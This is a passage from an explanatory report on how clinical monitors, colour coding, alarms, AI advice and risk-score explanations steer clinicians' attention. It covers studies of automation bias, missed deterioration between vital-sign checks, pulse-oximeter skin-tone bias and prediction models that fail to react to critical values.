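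| Item | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate of 101, flashing | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.23 |
| Breathing rate of 26, in steady white digits | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Lactate result, on the computer behind the nurse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A higher total means the nurse is more likely to look at that parameter, but these totals aren't probabilities, since they can exceed 1. Heart rate has by far the highest total, although it is the least important of the three.

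Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, used a shorter version of the model that keeps only expectancy and value, the two factors that should guide an expert. In the example, this version gives all three items the same total, 1.33, so the differences between their totals in the full model come entirely from the flashing and the position of the computer. The difference between the two versions' results is therefore a rough measure of misleading salience.

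Even the short version isn't a perfect guide to where a nurse should look. It gives a high expectancy to information that changes often. Gore and colleagues use the example of an altimeter during a steady descent, which pilots seldom need to watch because they know what it will show. By the same reasoning, a nurse has little reason to check a breathing rate that rises by one breath an hour, even though that steady rise may be the problem.

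A designer can't direct attention to the right parameter just by making everything important flash. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that whether viewers notice an alert also depends on their task and the rest of the display.

Grundgeiger and colleagues tested the short model on 61 anaesthetists, who wore eye trackers while they put a simulated patient to sleep. The predicted and actual shares of looking time correlated at 0.78 over the whole procedure. While the doctors were inserting the breathing tube, the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats per minute, and only 13 of the 61 noticed. The doctors spent over 90% of this phase looking at the patient, with good reason, and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. Senior doctors were no more aware of the situation than junior doctors.

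Doctors counted as aware only if they could state the heart rate to within 10% shortly afterwards. This was a strict test, since someone who had heard the beeps slow down and guessed 60 would have counted as unaware. Still, a doctor placing a breathing tube needs to know about a sudden fall in heart rate, and showing a number on a screen was a poor way to alert them.

### Where doctors look on a monitor

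In *What most captures the physician's interest when evaluating a multiparameter monitor*, Assunção, Barros and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 80 doctors with experience of neonatal intensive care. Each doctor read a short description of a premature baby on a ventilator, then watched a 30-second video of the baby's monitor to judge whether anything was abnormal. Within three seconds, 74 of the 80 had looked at the heart rate. The table shows the share of doctors who had looked at each item by a given time.

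| Item | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 92.5% | 96% | 98% |
| Pulse wave | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Oxygen saturation | 75% | 94% | 95% |
| Heart trace (electrocardiogram) | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| Breathing rate | 48% | 80% | 95% |
| Blood pressure | 35% | 63% | 98% |
| Temperature | 31% | 53% | 91% |
| Breathing curve | 26% | 49% | 73% |

The doctors may have looked at the heart rate first because it matters most in a sick newborn. But it was also at the top right of the screen, in green on black, while the breathing rate was lower down in white. The experiment used one layout on one model of monitor, so it can't separate the effect of importance from the effect of position. Assunção and colleagues suggest moving the items around to find out.

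Each doctor had also already seen a still image of the monitor for 20 seconds and knew where everything was, so the first three seconds were not quite a first look. A seven-second delay in reading a blood pressure rarely harms anyone. The reading order becomes dangerous when something interrupts the doctor after three seconds, as often happens on a real ward, or when the first number seems to explain the problem and the doctor stops looking.

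In other studies, clinicians looked most at different parameters. Roche, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring*, analysed 23 simulated operations, most of which included an emergency. The team leaders looked most often at blood pressure (an average of 108 glances in ten minutes), then exhaled carbon dioxide (59) and the heart trace (58). They glanced at the monitor's items about 45% more often in the emergencies than in the routine case, but didn't spend significantly longer looking at them. They still looked mainly at a few vital signs. Roche and colleagues recommend making the neglected vital signs easier to see when they are abnormal.

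The neonatal doctors neglected the breathing curve partly because of their task. In *Physicians' eye-tracking in neonatal intensive care*, doctors had to decide whether to adjust a baby's ventilator, and they looked at the curves far more than at the numbers. This fits Wickens's model, in which value depends on the task. It also means no single layout will suit everyone who uses the screen.

### Colours that make small and large problems look alike

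Many record systems show a result in red if it is outside the normal range. A potassium of 3.4 mmol/L and one of 2.4 mmol/L then appear in the same red, although the first is usually trivial and the second can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

Many displays show results outside the normal range in red, and laboratories usually set that range to include 95% of healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 independent blood tests, the chance that at least one result is red is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A sick patient will have several more red results. Suppose that seven are red, that one of them is dangerous, and that a hurried doctor reads three of the seven in no particular order. The chance that the doctor sees the dangerous one is three in seven, or 43%. The color helps by narrowing the search from 20 results to seven, but it doesn't help with the most important step, which is finding the dangerous result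 among the seven.

The neonatal experiment suggests that doctors don't make up for this by spotting the worst number at a glance. Each doctor saw a monitor showing normal values, a fast heart rate, or too much oxygen, and the version had no clear effect on what they looked at. In the first three seconds, 26 of 27 doctors looked at a heart rate of 185, and 23 of 25 looked at a normal one of 130. Only 17 of 28 looked at an oxygen saturation of 97%, which is too high for a premature baby because excess oxygen can damage the eyes and lungs, while 22 of 25 looked at a normal saturation of 94%. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the abnormal value attracted more attention. The doctors seem to have followed a routine and found the abnormality when they came to it.

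Assunção and colleagues didn't vary the colours, so their results can't show how much a better scheme would help. An obvious improvement is to add a second, stronger colour for values that need treatment now. Two almost equal values on either side of the new limit would still look very different, but both would be serious, and a doctor who sees either is likely to act.

### When the less urgent sound gets the faster response

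How urgent an alarm sounds to a listener, called its perceived urgency, should match its priority. But researchers found that listeners heard virtually no difference in urgency between the standard medium- and high-priority melodies from 2006. The 2020 amendment to the alarm standard introduced new sounds, partly to fix this.

In *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* (Ferreira, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), 27 students listened through headphones to the repeated beep of an oxygen saturation monitor. Occasionally a medium- or high-priority alarm interrupted the beeps, and the students had to press the matching key as fast as they could. The table shows their median response times.

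| Sound | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|
| Single pulse | 611 milliseconds | 674 milliseconds |
| Full pattern of pulses | 664 milliseconds | 700 milliseconds |

The students responded faster to the medium-priority sound both times, even though the researchers estimated that the full high-priority pattern was about twice as loud. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The researchers also recorded brain activity in another 29 students, who watched a silent film while the sounds played. The medium-priority pulse produced larger responses of the kinds associated with detecting a change and shifting attention to it.

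A likely explanation is that the medium-priority pulse contrasts more with the background beep. The energy of the high-priority pulse centres on a pitch of 1,526 hertz, close to the beep's 1,450, while the medium-priority pulse is much lower, at 825. The high-priority pulse was also only a third as long. In an operating theatre where a monitor beeps at every heartbeat, a medium-priority alarm from an infusion pump might stand out more than a high-priority one from the ventilator.

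A delay of 36 milliseconds has no clinical importance, and the students had no medical experience. Earlier experiments generally found faster responses to high-priority sounds. More usefully, the study found that the urgency of a sound depends on what else is playing, so a manufacturer who tests an alarm in a quiet room can't be sure how urgent it will sound on a ward.

### What a highlight does to everything else

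Highlighting one item can make people search the rest less carefully. Doctors who tried the Learning Electronic Medical Record feared this, but the best measurements of the effect come from flight simulators. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies of how often pilots failed to notice unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway.

A "highway in the sky" is a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to follow. Pilots who flew with one missed 55% of very surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Part of the problem was that the display worked well, which gave pilots a good reason to keep looking at it.

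Putting information in the line of sight didn't solve the problem either. Head-up displays project flight data onto the pilot's view through the windscreen, which makes it much easier to look from one to the other. Even with a clear view, pilots have to pay attention to an event to see it, and those who used head-up displays missed 36% of outside events, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

These comparisons combine experiments with different pilots and events, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Hospital records also differ from runways because a neglected value will still be there a minute later. But the surgical patient's potassium value, shown in red, may have the same effect, giving a hurried doctor something definite to deal with and less reason to check the patient's breathing rate.

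Wickens and colleagues also used an extended version of the attention model to predict how often pilots would miss events with displays that airlines hadn't yet introduced. For a display of nearby traffic, it predicted that pilots would miss 52% of surprising outside events, or 83% if they were dealing with an engine failure at the same time. The model's predictions for existing studies correlated with the actual miss rates at 0.73, and all six were within 14 percentage points of those rates. A hospital could use this kind of simulation to rule out bad screen designs with little effort, but it would still need to test the remaining designs on people.

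### Trusting the system's answer

Sometimes a clinician looks at the right value but misjudges it because the software suggested something else. This is an example of automation bias, which is undue reliance on a system's output. A nurse worried about a grey, sweating patient, for example, might see a low risk score and decide to wait.

In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. To explain the predictions, the researchers also showed half the clinicians images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

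| Help given | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 percentage points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the bias, but with the explanations, clinicians recovered only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, which could be due to chance.

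The harm from bad advice was about four times the benefit from good advice. If *f* is the share of patients for whom the model behaves like the biased one, clinicians without explanations gain overall only if:

(1 − *f*) × 2.9 > *f* × 11.3

So *f* must be below about 20%. With explanations, the same calculation gives a limit of about 33%, though the difference between the two limits depends on small and uncertain effects.

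That experiment began before ChatGPT's release, and researchers have since tested other kinds of advice in more realistic conditions. The results range from reassuring to alarming, depending largely on how obvious the errors are.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure, then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those for which they asked a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

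This result is much better than Jabbour's, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already chosen their own doses. A doctor who has just decided on a small dose will notice a recommendation for a huge one. On a ward, clinicians usually see the ranking first and form an opinion while looking at it.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking recordings. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but didn't look back more often at the monitor or chart to find out what was wrong. Nor did they clearly pay more attention to the system's explanations when its advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness also didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it, so a survey in which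 staff praise the explanations is weak evidence that anyone uses them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* similarly argues that neither trust ratings nor final decisions show whether people went back to the original evidence.

Subtler errors mislead far more people. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

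Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into its answers for some of the doctors. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, although they were free to ignore the advice.

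The layout of the advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, by then an old model. When the model's first choice was wrong, the radiologists followed it this often:

| Form of the answer | Wrong advice followed |
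|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood | 63–80% |

The radiologists mostly chose the item at the top of the list, although doctors learn to list alternatives to help them keep an open mind. The wrong answers didn't all come from the same cases, so part of the difference may reflect how hard those cases were. Still, the result is a warning for any system that shows patients or values in ranked order.

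Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, and the other two forms had no significant effect. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Explaining AI predictions from images has had similarly modest benefits. In one study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, an AI prediction raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the pixels behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, and that further gain could be due to chance.

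### What a list of contributions means

Many risk scores come with a list of the parameters that "drove" them, which is meant to explain a high score to clinicians. The list shows only how those parameters made the model's score for this patient differ from its score for some reference patient.

For a logistic regression, the contribution of each parameter is its weight times its distance from the reference value:

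contribution = *b*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − reference value)

A model like the earlier invented one, but with age and potassium added as inputs, scores an 85-year-old patient. Its sum starts at −5.5 for the reference patient.

| Parameter | Patient | Reference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 85 | 60 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Breathing rate | 22 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
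| Pulse | 100 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 6.9 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

The contributions add up to 3.81, so *z* is −1.69 and the estimated risk is 15.6%. A screen with room for three items will list age, lactate and breathing rate.

Potassium ranks last, although it is the only value in the table that could stop the patient's heart within minutes. In this example, doctors in the training records nearly always treated high potassium in time, so the model gives it little weight when forecasting risk.

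Age ranks first, but clinicians cannot treat it. Lactate deserves attention, but it is mostly a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. A drug that only lowered lactate would improve the score and leave the patient just as ill.

The ranking can also change while the patient stays the same. Suppose the model received the breathing rate twice, from the monitor and from the nurse's chart, and training split the weight evenly between the two. Each would contribute 0.36, and breathing would drop from third place to below the pulse. Changing the reference patient would also change the ranking. If the reference were the average patient on a ward for the elderly, aged 85, this patient's age would contribute nothing.

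More flexible models need a more complicated calculation, because the effect of one parameter depends on the others. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from a method for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The software imagines revealing the patient's values to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the risk, and averages the changes over every possible order:

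*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [risk once *i* is revealed − risk just before]

Suppose that a model estimates these risks:

| Values revealed | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fast pulse only | 4% |
| Low blood pressure only | 6% |
| Both | 16% |

The pulse adds 2 percentage points if it is revealed first and 10 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The blood pressure adds 4 or 12, which averages to 8. Together they account for the full 14-point rise. Most of the danger lies in the combination, which may mean that the patient is bleeding, but the list shows two separate items of middling size. A model like eCARTv5, with 97 predictors, has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations of revealed values, so practical software relies on shortcuts.

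Contribution lists are useful for checking the inputs. If an oxygen saturation of 40% tops the list but the patient is sitting up and chatting, the sensor has probably slipped and the nurse can disregard the score. The list is much less reliable as a guide to what to treat, so "values that raised the score" would be a safer heading than "reasons for deterioration".

A hospital can test whether staff read these lists critically by showing them incorrect ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the parameters and contributions behind a recommended insulin dose, had experts remove any that happened to be plausible, and showed the results to doctors without warning them. If doctors are as confident with a shuffled list as with the real one, the list is not helping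 them judge the recommendation.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can summarise a patient's record in a paragraph, which is a more selective way to emphasise information than any colour scheme. If a patient has roughly 310 vital signs and laboratory results a day, as in the paediatric unit that Manor-Shulman and colleagues studied, a summary that mentions ten of them omits 97%. A summary is meant to leave out most measurements, so it should be judged by whether the omitted ones would have changed the patient's care rather than by how many there are.

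For the man who had bowel surgery two days ago, a summary might read, "Potassium 6.4, treatment started. Observations slightly raised, otherwise stable." The first sentence is true, and each vital sign is only slightly abnormal. But the summary leaves out his usual heart rate of 76 and the lactate result of 2.9, which no one has opened. "Stable" is an inference that appears nowhere in the record, and a doctor could easily mistake it for a colleague's observation.

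An omission from the text is harder to catch than a badly chosen highlight. An unhighlighted lactate value is still on the screen in small type, where a doctor may notice it by chance. If the text leaves the lactate out, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. In terms of the attention model, the lactate then has no salience, and finding it takes more effort because the doctor has to search the record instead of glancing at the screen.

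*Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, assured writing makes automation bias more likely, though the review found no study that had tested this directly. The experiments with GPT-4 and ChatGPT tested diagnostic advice, which a doctor can compare with the facts of the case, whereas a doctor who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with. A fair test of summaries would count false statements, unsupported judgements and important omissions separately, because a model can make fewer false statements by writing less, but it then leaves out more important information.

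### When highlighting is worth it

Good displays can help clinicians detect changes much faster. Visual Patient, a display for anaesthetists, replaces numbers and curves with an animated figure of the patient that changes with the vital signs. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* describes a test in which 38 anaesthetists could see the display only from the corner of the eye. With a conventional monitor, they correctly identified a median of 3 changes in vital signs in each of two scenarios. With the figure, the medians were 12 and 8. In another study, 32 anaesthetists looked at more vital signs, and for longer, when they used the figure.

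This may be partly because the figure makes every vital sign easier to see, so no parameter gains attention at the expense of the rest. Doctors can also read it with their peripheral vision, which is where the monitor is when they are inserting a breathing tube. *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, by researchers who created the figure, cites a realistic simulation in which the figure helped teams work out what was wrong with the patient. The evidence comes from simulations, and the figure's inventors may be biased in its favor, but a rise from 3 to 12 is too large to dismiss.

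A display that does select can help some patients and harm others. Let *r* be the share of cases in which it highlights the value that matters. Highlighting increases the number of important values that clinicians notice if:

*r* × *gain* > (1 − *r*) × *loss*

The gain is how much more often clinicians notice the important value when the display highlights it than when it highlights nothing, and the loss is how much less often they notice it when the display highlights something else.

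In the flight simulators, pilots noticed 67% of the surprising events outside without the highway display and 45% with it, which suggests a loss of 22 percentage points. If a correct highlight raised the rate from 67% to 95%, the gain would be 28 points, and *r* would have to exceed 22 / 50, or 44%. But a system is most likely to overlook unusual problems, and missing them may also do the most harm. If each of those misses did three times as much harm, *r* would have to exceed 70%.

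In the worst case, clinicians would notice every value a highlight marked and no others. The highlight would still help if it marked the right value more often than clinicians would have found it unaided. Only 13 of the 61 anaesthetists (21%) noticed the fall in heart rate, so a highlight that was right in a quarter of such cases would have beaten the plain monitor. In the neonatal experiment, over 90% of the doctors had looked at nearly every number within ten seconds. They may not have understood everything they looked at, but a highlight on that screen would have to be right almost every time to guarantee more good than harm.

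## Why are some deteriorating patients never flagged?

A highlight or an alert helps only if the system has the right data, detects the danger and gets the message to someone. If any of these steps fails, a patient who is getting worse can look well on screen. Staff notice these failures less often than false alarms because a missing alert gives them nothing to respond to.

### Nobody measures the change

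On most surgical wards, nurses measure vital signs every four to six hours. Sun, Sessler and colleagues (2015), in *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent*, looked at what happens in between. They enrolled 1,500 patients recovering from surgery other than heart surgery, in Cleveland and in Hamilton, Ontario, and recorded their oxygen saturation every minute for up to 48 hours. The staff couldn't see these readings, so they couldn't act on them. Of the 833 patients with enough data, 37% had at least one episode below 90% that lasted an hour or more, and 11% had one that lasted six hours or more. (The researchers smoothed the readings first, so the saturation could briefly rise above 90% during an episode.)

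Researchers compared the oxygen saturation recordings of 594 of the Cleveland patients with the nurses' charts. Only 5% of the charts contained a reading below 90%. Of the 237 patients whose saturation stayed below 90% for at least an hour, 214 (90%) had no reading that low in their charts. One patient spent 2,026 minutes (nearly 34 hours) below 90%, but the lowest of the nurses' 12 readings was 92%.

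The gaps between readings explain only part of this. Nurses took a median of 5.6 readings a day, or one every 4.3 hours, so a one-hour episode had about a 23% chance of including a reading. A six-hour episode should almost always have included one, yet 68 patients with no low reading in their charts had an episode of more than six hours. Sun and colleagues suspect that taking the measurement raises the saturation, because staff wake the patient, who then breathes better for a while. Some nurses also respond to a poor reading by encouraging the patient to breathe deeply, and chart the better number that follows. The deep breathing helps the patient for a few minutes, but software that reads the chart has no record of the poor reading.

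A warning score can't reflect readings that were never charted. One patient spent 34 hours with an oxygen saturation below 90%, but the charted readings never scored more than 2 points for saturation under NEWS2. A charted reading of 89% would have scored 3 and brought the medical team to the patient.

*Incidence, Severity, and Detection of Blood Pressure Perturbations after Abdominal Surgery* (Turan, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar study of blood pressure. About a fifth of patients had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg for at least 15 minutes in a row, and routine checks missed about half of these episodes, according to a summary in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026). The review *Continuous Blood Pressure Monitoring in Patients Having Surgery* reports that wards miss about 80% of episodes when the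 limit is 70 mm Hg. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* claims that four-hourly checks "nearly always" miss both low blood pressure and low oxygen, which fits the oxygen results better than the blood pressure results.

Patients can have abnormal readings that staff miss without deteriorating. In *Postoperative hypotension in patients recovering from noncardiac surgery*, Flick, Stemmler and colleagues (2026) took hourly cuff readings from 1,002 patients in Hamburg and hid the ward readings from staff. Mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mm Hg at least once in 37.7% of patients, but below 55 in only 9.1%. Complications were about as common in patients with low pressure (28.3%) as in the rest (27.1%), although unplanned admissions to intensive care were more common (4.0% against 1.3%). The paper also cites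 an earlier finding that about half of patients with low pressure after surgery had readings just as low before it. *Continuous monitoring of vital sign abnormalities*, a study of 500 surgical patients, found no significant link between the total time with abnormal vital signs and later serious events. The share of patients who come to harm because nobody measured a change is therefore probably far smaller than the 90% in the Cleveland study might suggest.

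Continuous monitoring helps, but its benefit is limited. In the trial by Khanna and colleagues, two wards in North Carolina alternated roughly every four weeks between hiding continuous readings from nurses and showing them, with alerts sent to the nurses' phones. Among 798 higher-risk patients, the median time below 90% oxygen saturation in the first 48 hours was 103.5 minutes with the readings hidden and 70.8 minutes with them shown. Time with low blood pressure didn't fall significantly, but it was short in both groups. Even with the alerts on, half the patients spent more than an hour below the saturation level that was supposed to trigger one.

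### The sensor reads too high

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or earlobe and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each colour the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Manufacturers calibrate the device on volunteers, and if few of them have dark skin, its readings may be too high for dark-skinned patients.

Studies comparing pulse oximeters with arterial blood samples have found that the devices can miss low oxygen in people with darker skin, Healthcare Dive reports. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues examined oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable. Blood samples showed a true saturation below 88% for 11.7% of these readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The researchers used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

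An oximeter error of a few percentage points can change a patient's place on a list. Suppose two patients breathing air both have a true oxygen saturation of 90%, a breathing rate of 22 and a pulse of 95, with everything else normal. The oximeter reads 90% for one patient and 94% for the other.

| | Accurate reading | Reading 4 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed saturation | 90% | 94% |
| NEWS2 points for saturation | 3 | 1 |
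| NEWS2 points for breathing rate | 2 | 2 |
| NEWS2 points for pulse | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |
| Response | Urgent medical assessment, hourly measurements | A nurse decides, next measurements within 4–6 hours |

If a monitoring system flags only one of two equally ill patients, only that patient sees a doctor. The other patient also gets fewer measurements, so there are fewer chances to correct the error.

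Comparing patients with their own baselines would reduce the problem. If the oximeter always reads 4 points too high, the error is in both the baseline and the new reading, so it cancels out when the system subtracts one from the other. But if the error grows as saturation falls, the device will also make a decline look smaller than it is.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed stricter testing of pulse oximeters in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which would replace its 2013 guidance. In April 2026, the FDA still labelled the document a draft and "not for implementation". The draft recommends testing each device on at least 150 people, according to Healthcare Dive, spread across three groups by skin tone. Researchers would assess skin tone both by eye, on a ten-shade scale, and by calculation from a measurement of the skin. A device that performed comparably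 across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on its label.

Even the final version wouldn't be binding, and manufacturers have largely ignored the existing advice. In an analysis of the FDA's clearance summaries for pulse oximeters, described in Sleep Review, only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A manufacturer might have tested a varied group without mentioning it in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter would have no way to tell.

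### The model doesn't react to a dangerous value

A prediction model can receive a correct, alarming measurement and still rate the patient as low risk. To test for this, Pias, Afrose and colleagues trained several common types of model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care records, mainly from a Boston hospital (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, 2025). They then invented patients whom any model should have rated as high risk.

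The researchers took the records of five real survivors with healthy vital signs and changed one or more parameters to critically high or low values for the whole 48 hours. They also created 12 cases of gradual deterioration from the records of three other survivors. In total, they generated 177,507 cases. The table shows the share that three of the models recognised as high risk. An LSTM is a neural network that reads measurements in time order, and the channel-wise version processes each parameter separately before combining them.

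| Model | One critical parameter | Several critical parameters | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM had an advantage in the last column because the researchers created those 12 cases by changing a healthy record step by step in whichever direction most increased the LSTM's error. For a survivor, changes in that direction raise the LSTM's predicted risk of death.

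Some of the failures would put patients in the wrong order. The channel-wise LSTM estimated a 58% risk of death for a patient with a moderate brain injury, but a 1% risk for a patient with the same eye and speech responses who made no movement. For patients with a body temperature below 34 °C, it estimated a risk of at most 8%, below its 22% alert threshold.

Logistic regression fails for a simple reason. It gives each input a single weight, so risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases, whereas a breathing rate can be dangerously high or dangerously low. The invented model from earlier in this report adds 0.12 to *z* for every breath per minute above 16, so it subtracts 0.12 for every breath below. If an opioid slows a patient's breathing to 6 breaths per minute, and the pulse and lactate are at their reference values, then:

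*z* = −5.5 + 0.12 × (6 − 16) = −6.7

The model estimates a risk of 0.12% for a patient who breathes slowly, compared with 0.41% for one who breathes normally. It would therefore rank a patient who may be about to stop breathing below a healthy one. NEWS2 avoids this mistake because it gives points for slow breathing as well as fast.

More flexible models can learn that both extremes are dangerous, but only if the training data include enough patients at both, and most values in these data were close to the middle. Pias and colleagues tried giving deaths more weight in training and adding artificial examples of them, but neither reliably helped. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reacted more than the LSTM but still failed to recognise very slow breathing or a very high temperature as dangerous.

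The percentages in the table overstate how often such models would fail on a ward. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the other 177,489 using published normal ranges, counting every patient with a sustained critical value as a death. Many such patients survive with treatment, so a low predicted risk may be accurate. Some of the invented patients are also unlikely to exist, such as one who talks normally but does not move in response to anything. The study tested research models, not products that hospitals had bought.

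A model should give a higher risk when a vital sign becomes critical. But when healthy patients' records were changed so that six vital signs were all critically high, the logistic regression model gave every case a lower risk than the original patient. Testing the model on past patients might never reveal this error, because patients with such extreme values are rare. A hospital can protect them by keeping fixed limits for extreme values alongside the model.

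### The model learns what clinicians worry about

Hospital records show what clinicians chose to measure as well as how ill the patient was, and the choice can be more informative than the measurement. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed laboratory tests for 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and, for repeated tests, the time since the previous one. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these tests (68%).

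The white blood cell count, a common test for infection, shows why:

| White blood cell count | When the doctor ordered it | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

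Doctors seldom order a blood test at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about the patient. The order therefore reflects the doctor's examination and experience, most of which is never recorded as data.

Agniel and colleagues studied both outpatients and inpatients. People who have blood taken at 4 a.m. are usually in hospital, and the study found that this explained some of the link between hour and survival but not all of it. The models were also deliberately simple, using one type of test at a time, and they predicted three-year survival rather than imminent deterioration on a ward. But the study of operational logs found that a model for inpatients can use the same shortcut.

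This is a problem for a patient nobody is worried about. Take two patients with the same internal bleeding, a breathing rate of 22, a pulse of 100 and a lactate of 3 mmol/L. A doctor is concerned about the first and orders a lactate test. Nobody orders one for the second, so the software fills in a normal value of 1. Suppose that the invented model has also learned to add 0.7 to *z* whenever someone has ordered a lactate test:

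| | Lactate ordered | Lactate not ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate and pulse | +1.32 | +1.32 |
| Lactate result | +1.00 | 0 |
| Fact of the order | +0.70 | 0 |
| *z*, starting from −5.5 | −2.48 | −4.18 |
| Estimated risk | 7.7% | 1.5% |

The model estimates the first patient's risk as five times the second's, although their physical condition is the same. With an alert threshold of 3%, it flags only the first patient, whose doctor is already worried, and not the second, who needs the alert more.

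This model would do well in a standard test on old records, because doctors' worries are often justified. Sicker patients also have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that surgical patients in a severely ill category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Researchers can at least measure how much a model depends on measurement patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), for example, reports their contribution separately.

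Clinicians' behaviour can be a useful input if the designers are open about it. The CONCERN warning system deliberately uses nurses' charting patterns as a sign of concern. This could alert the whole team to one nurse's worry, but it can't help a patient who hasn't worried anyone.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example of both problems, poor recall and dependence on clinicians' suspicions, is a sepsis prediction model. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built it into its software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had tested it in a large independent study.

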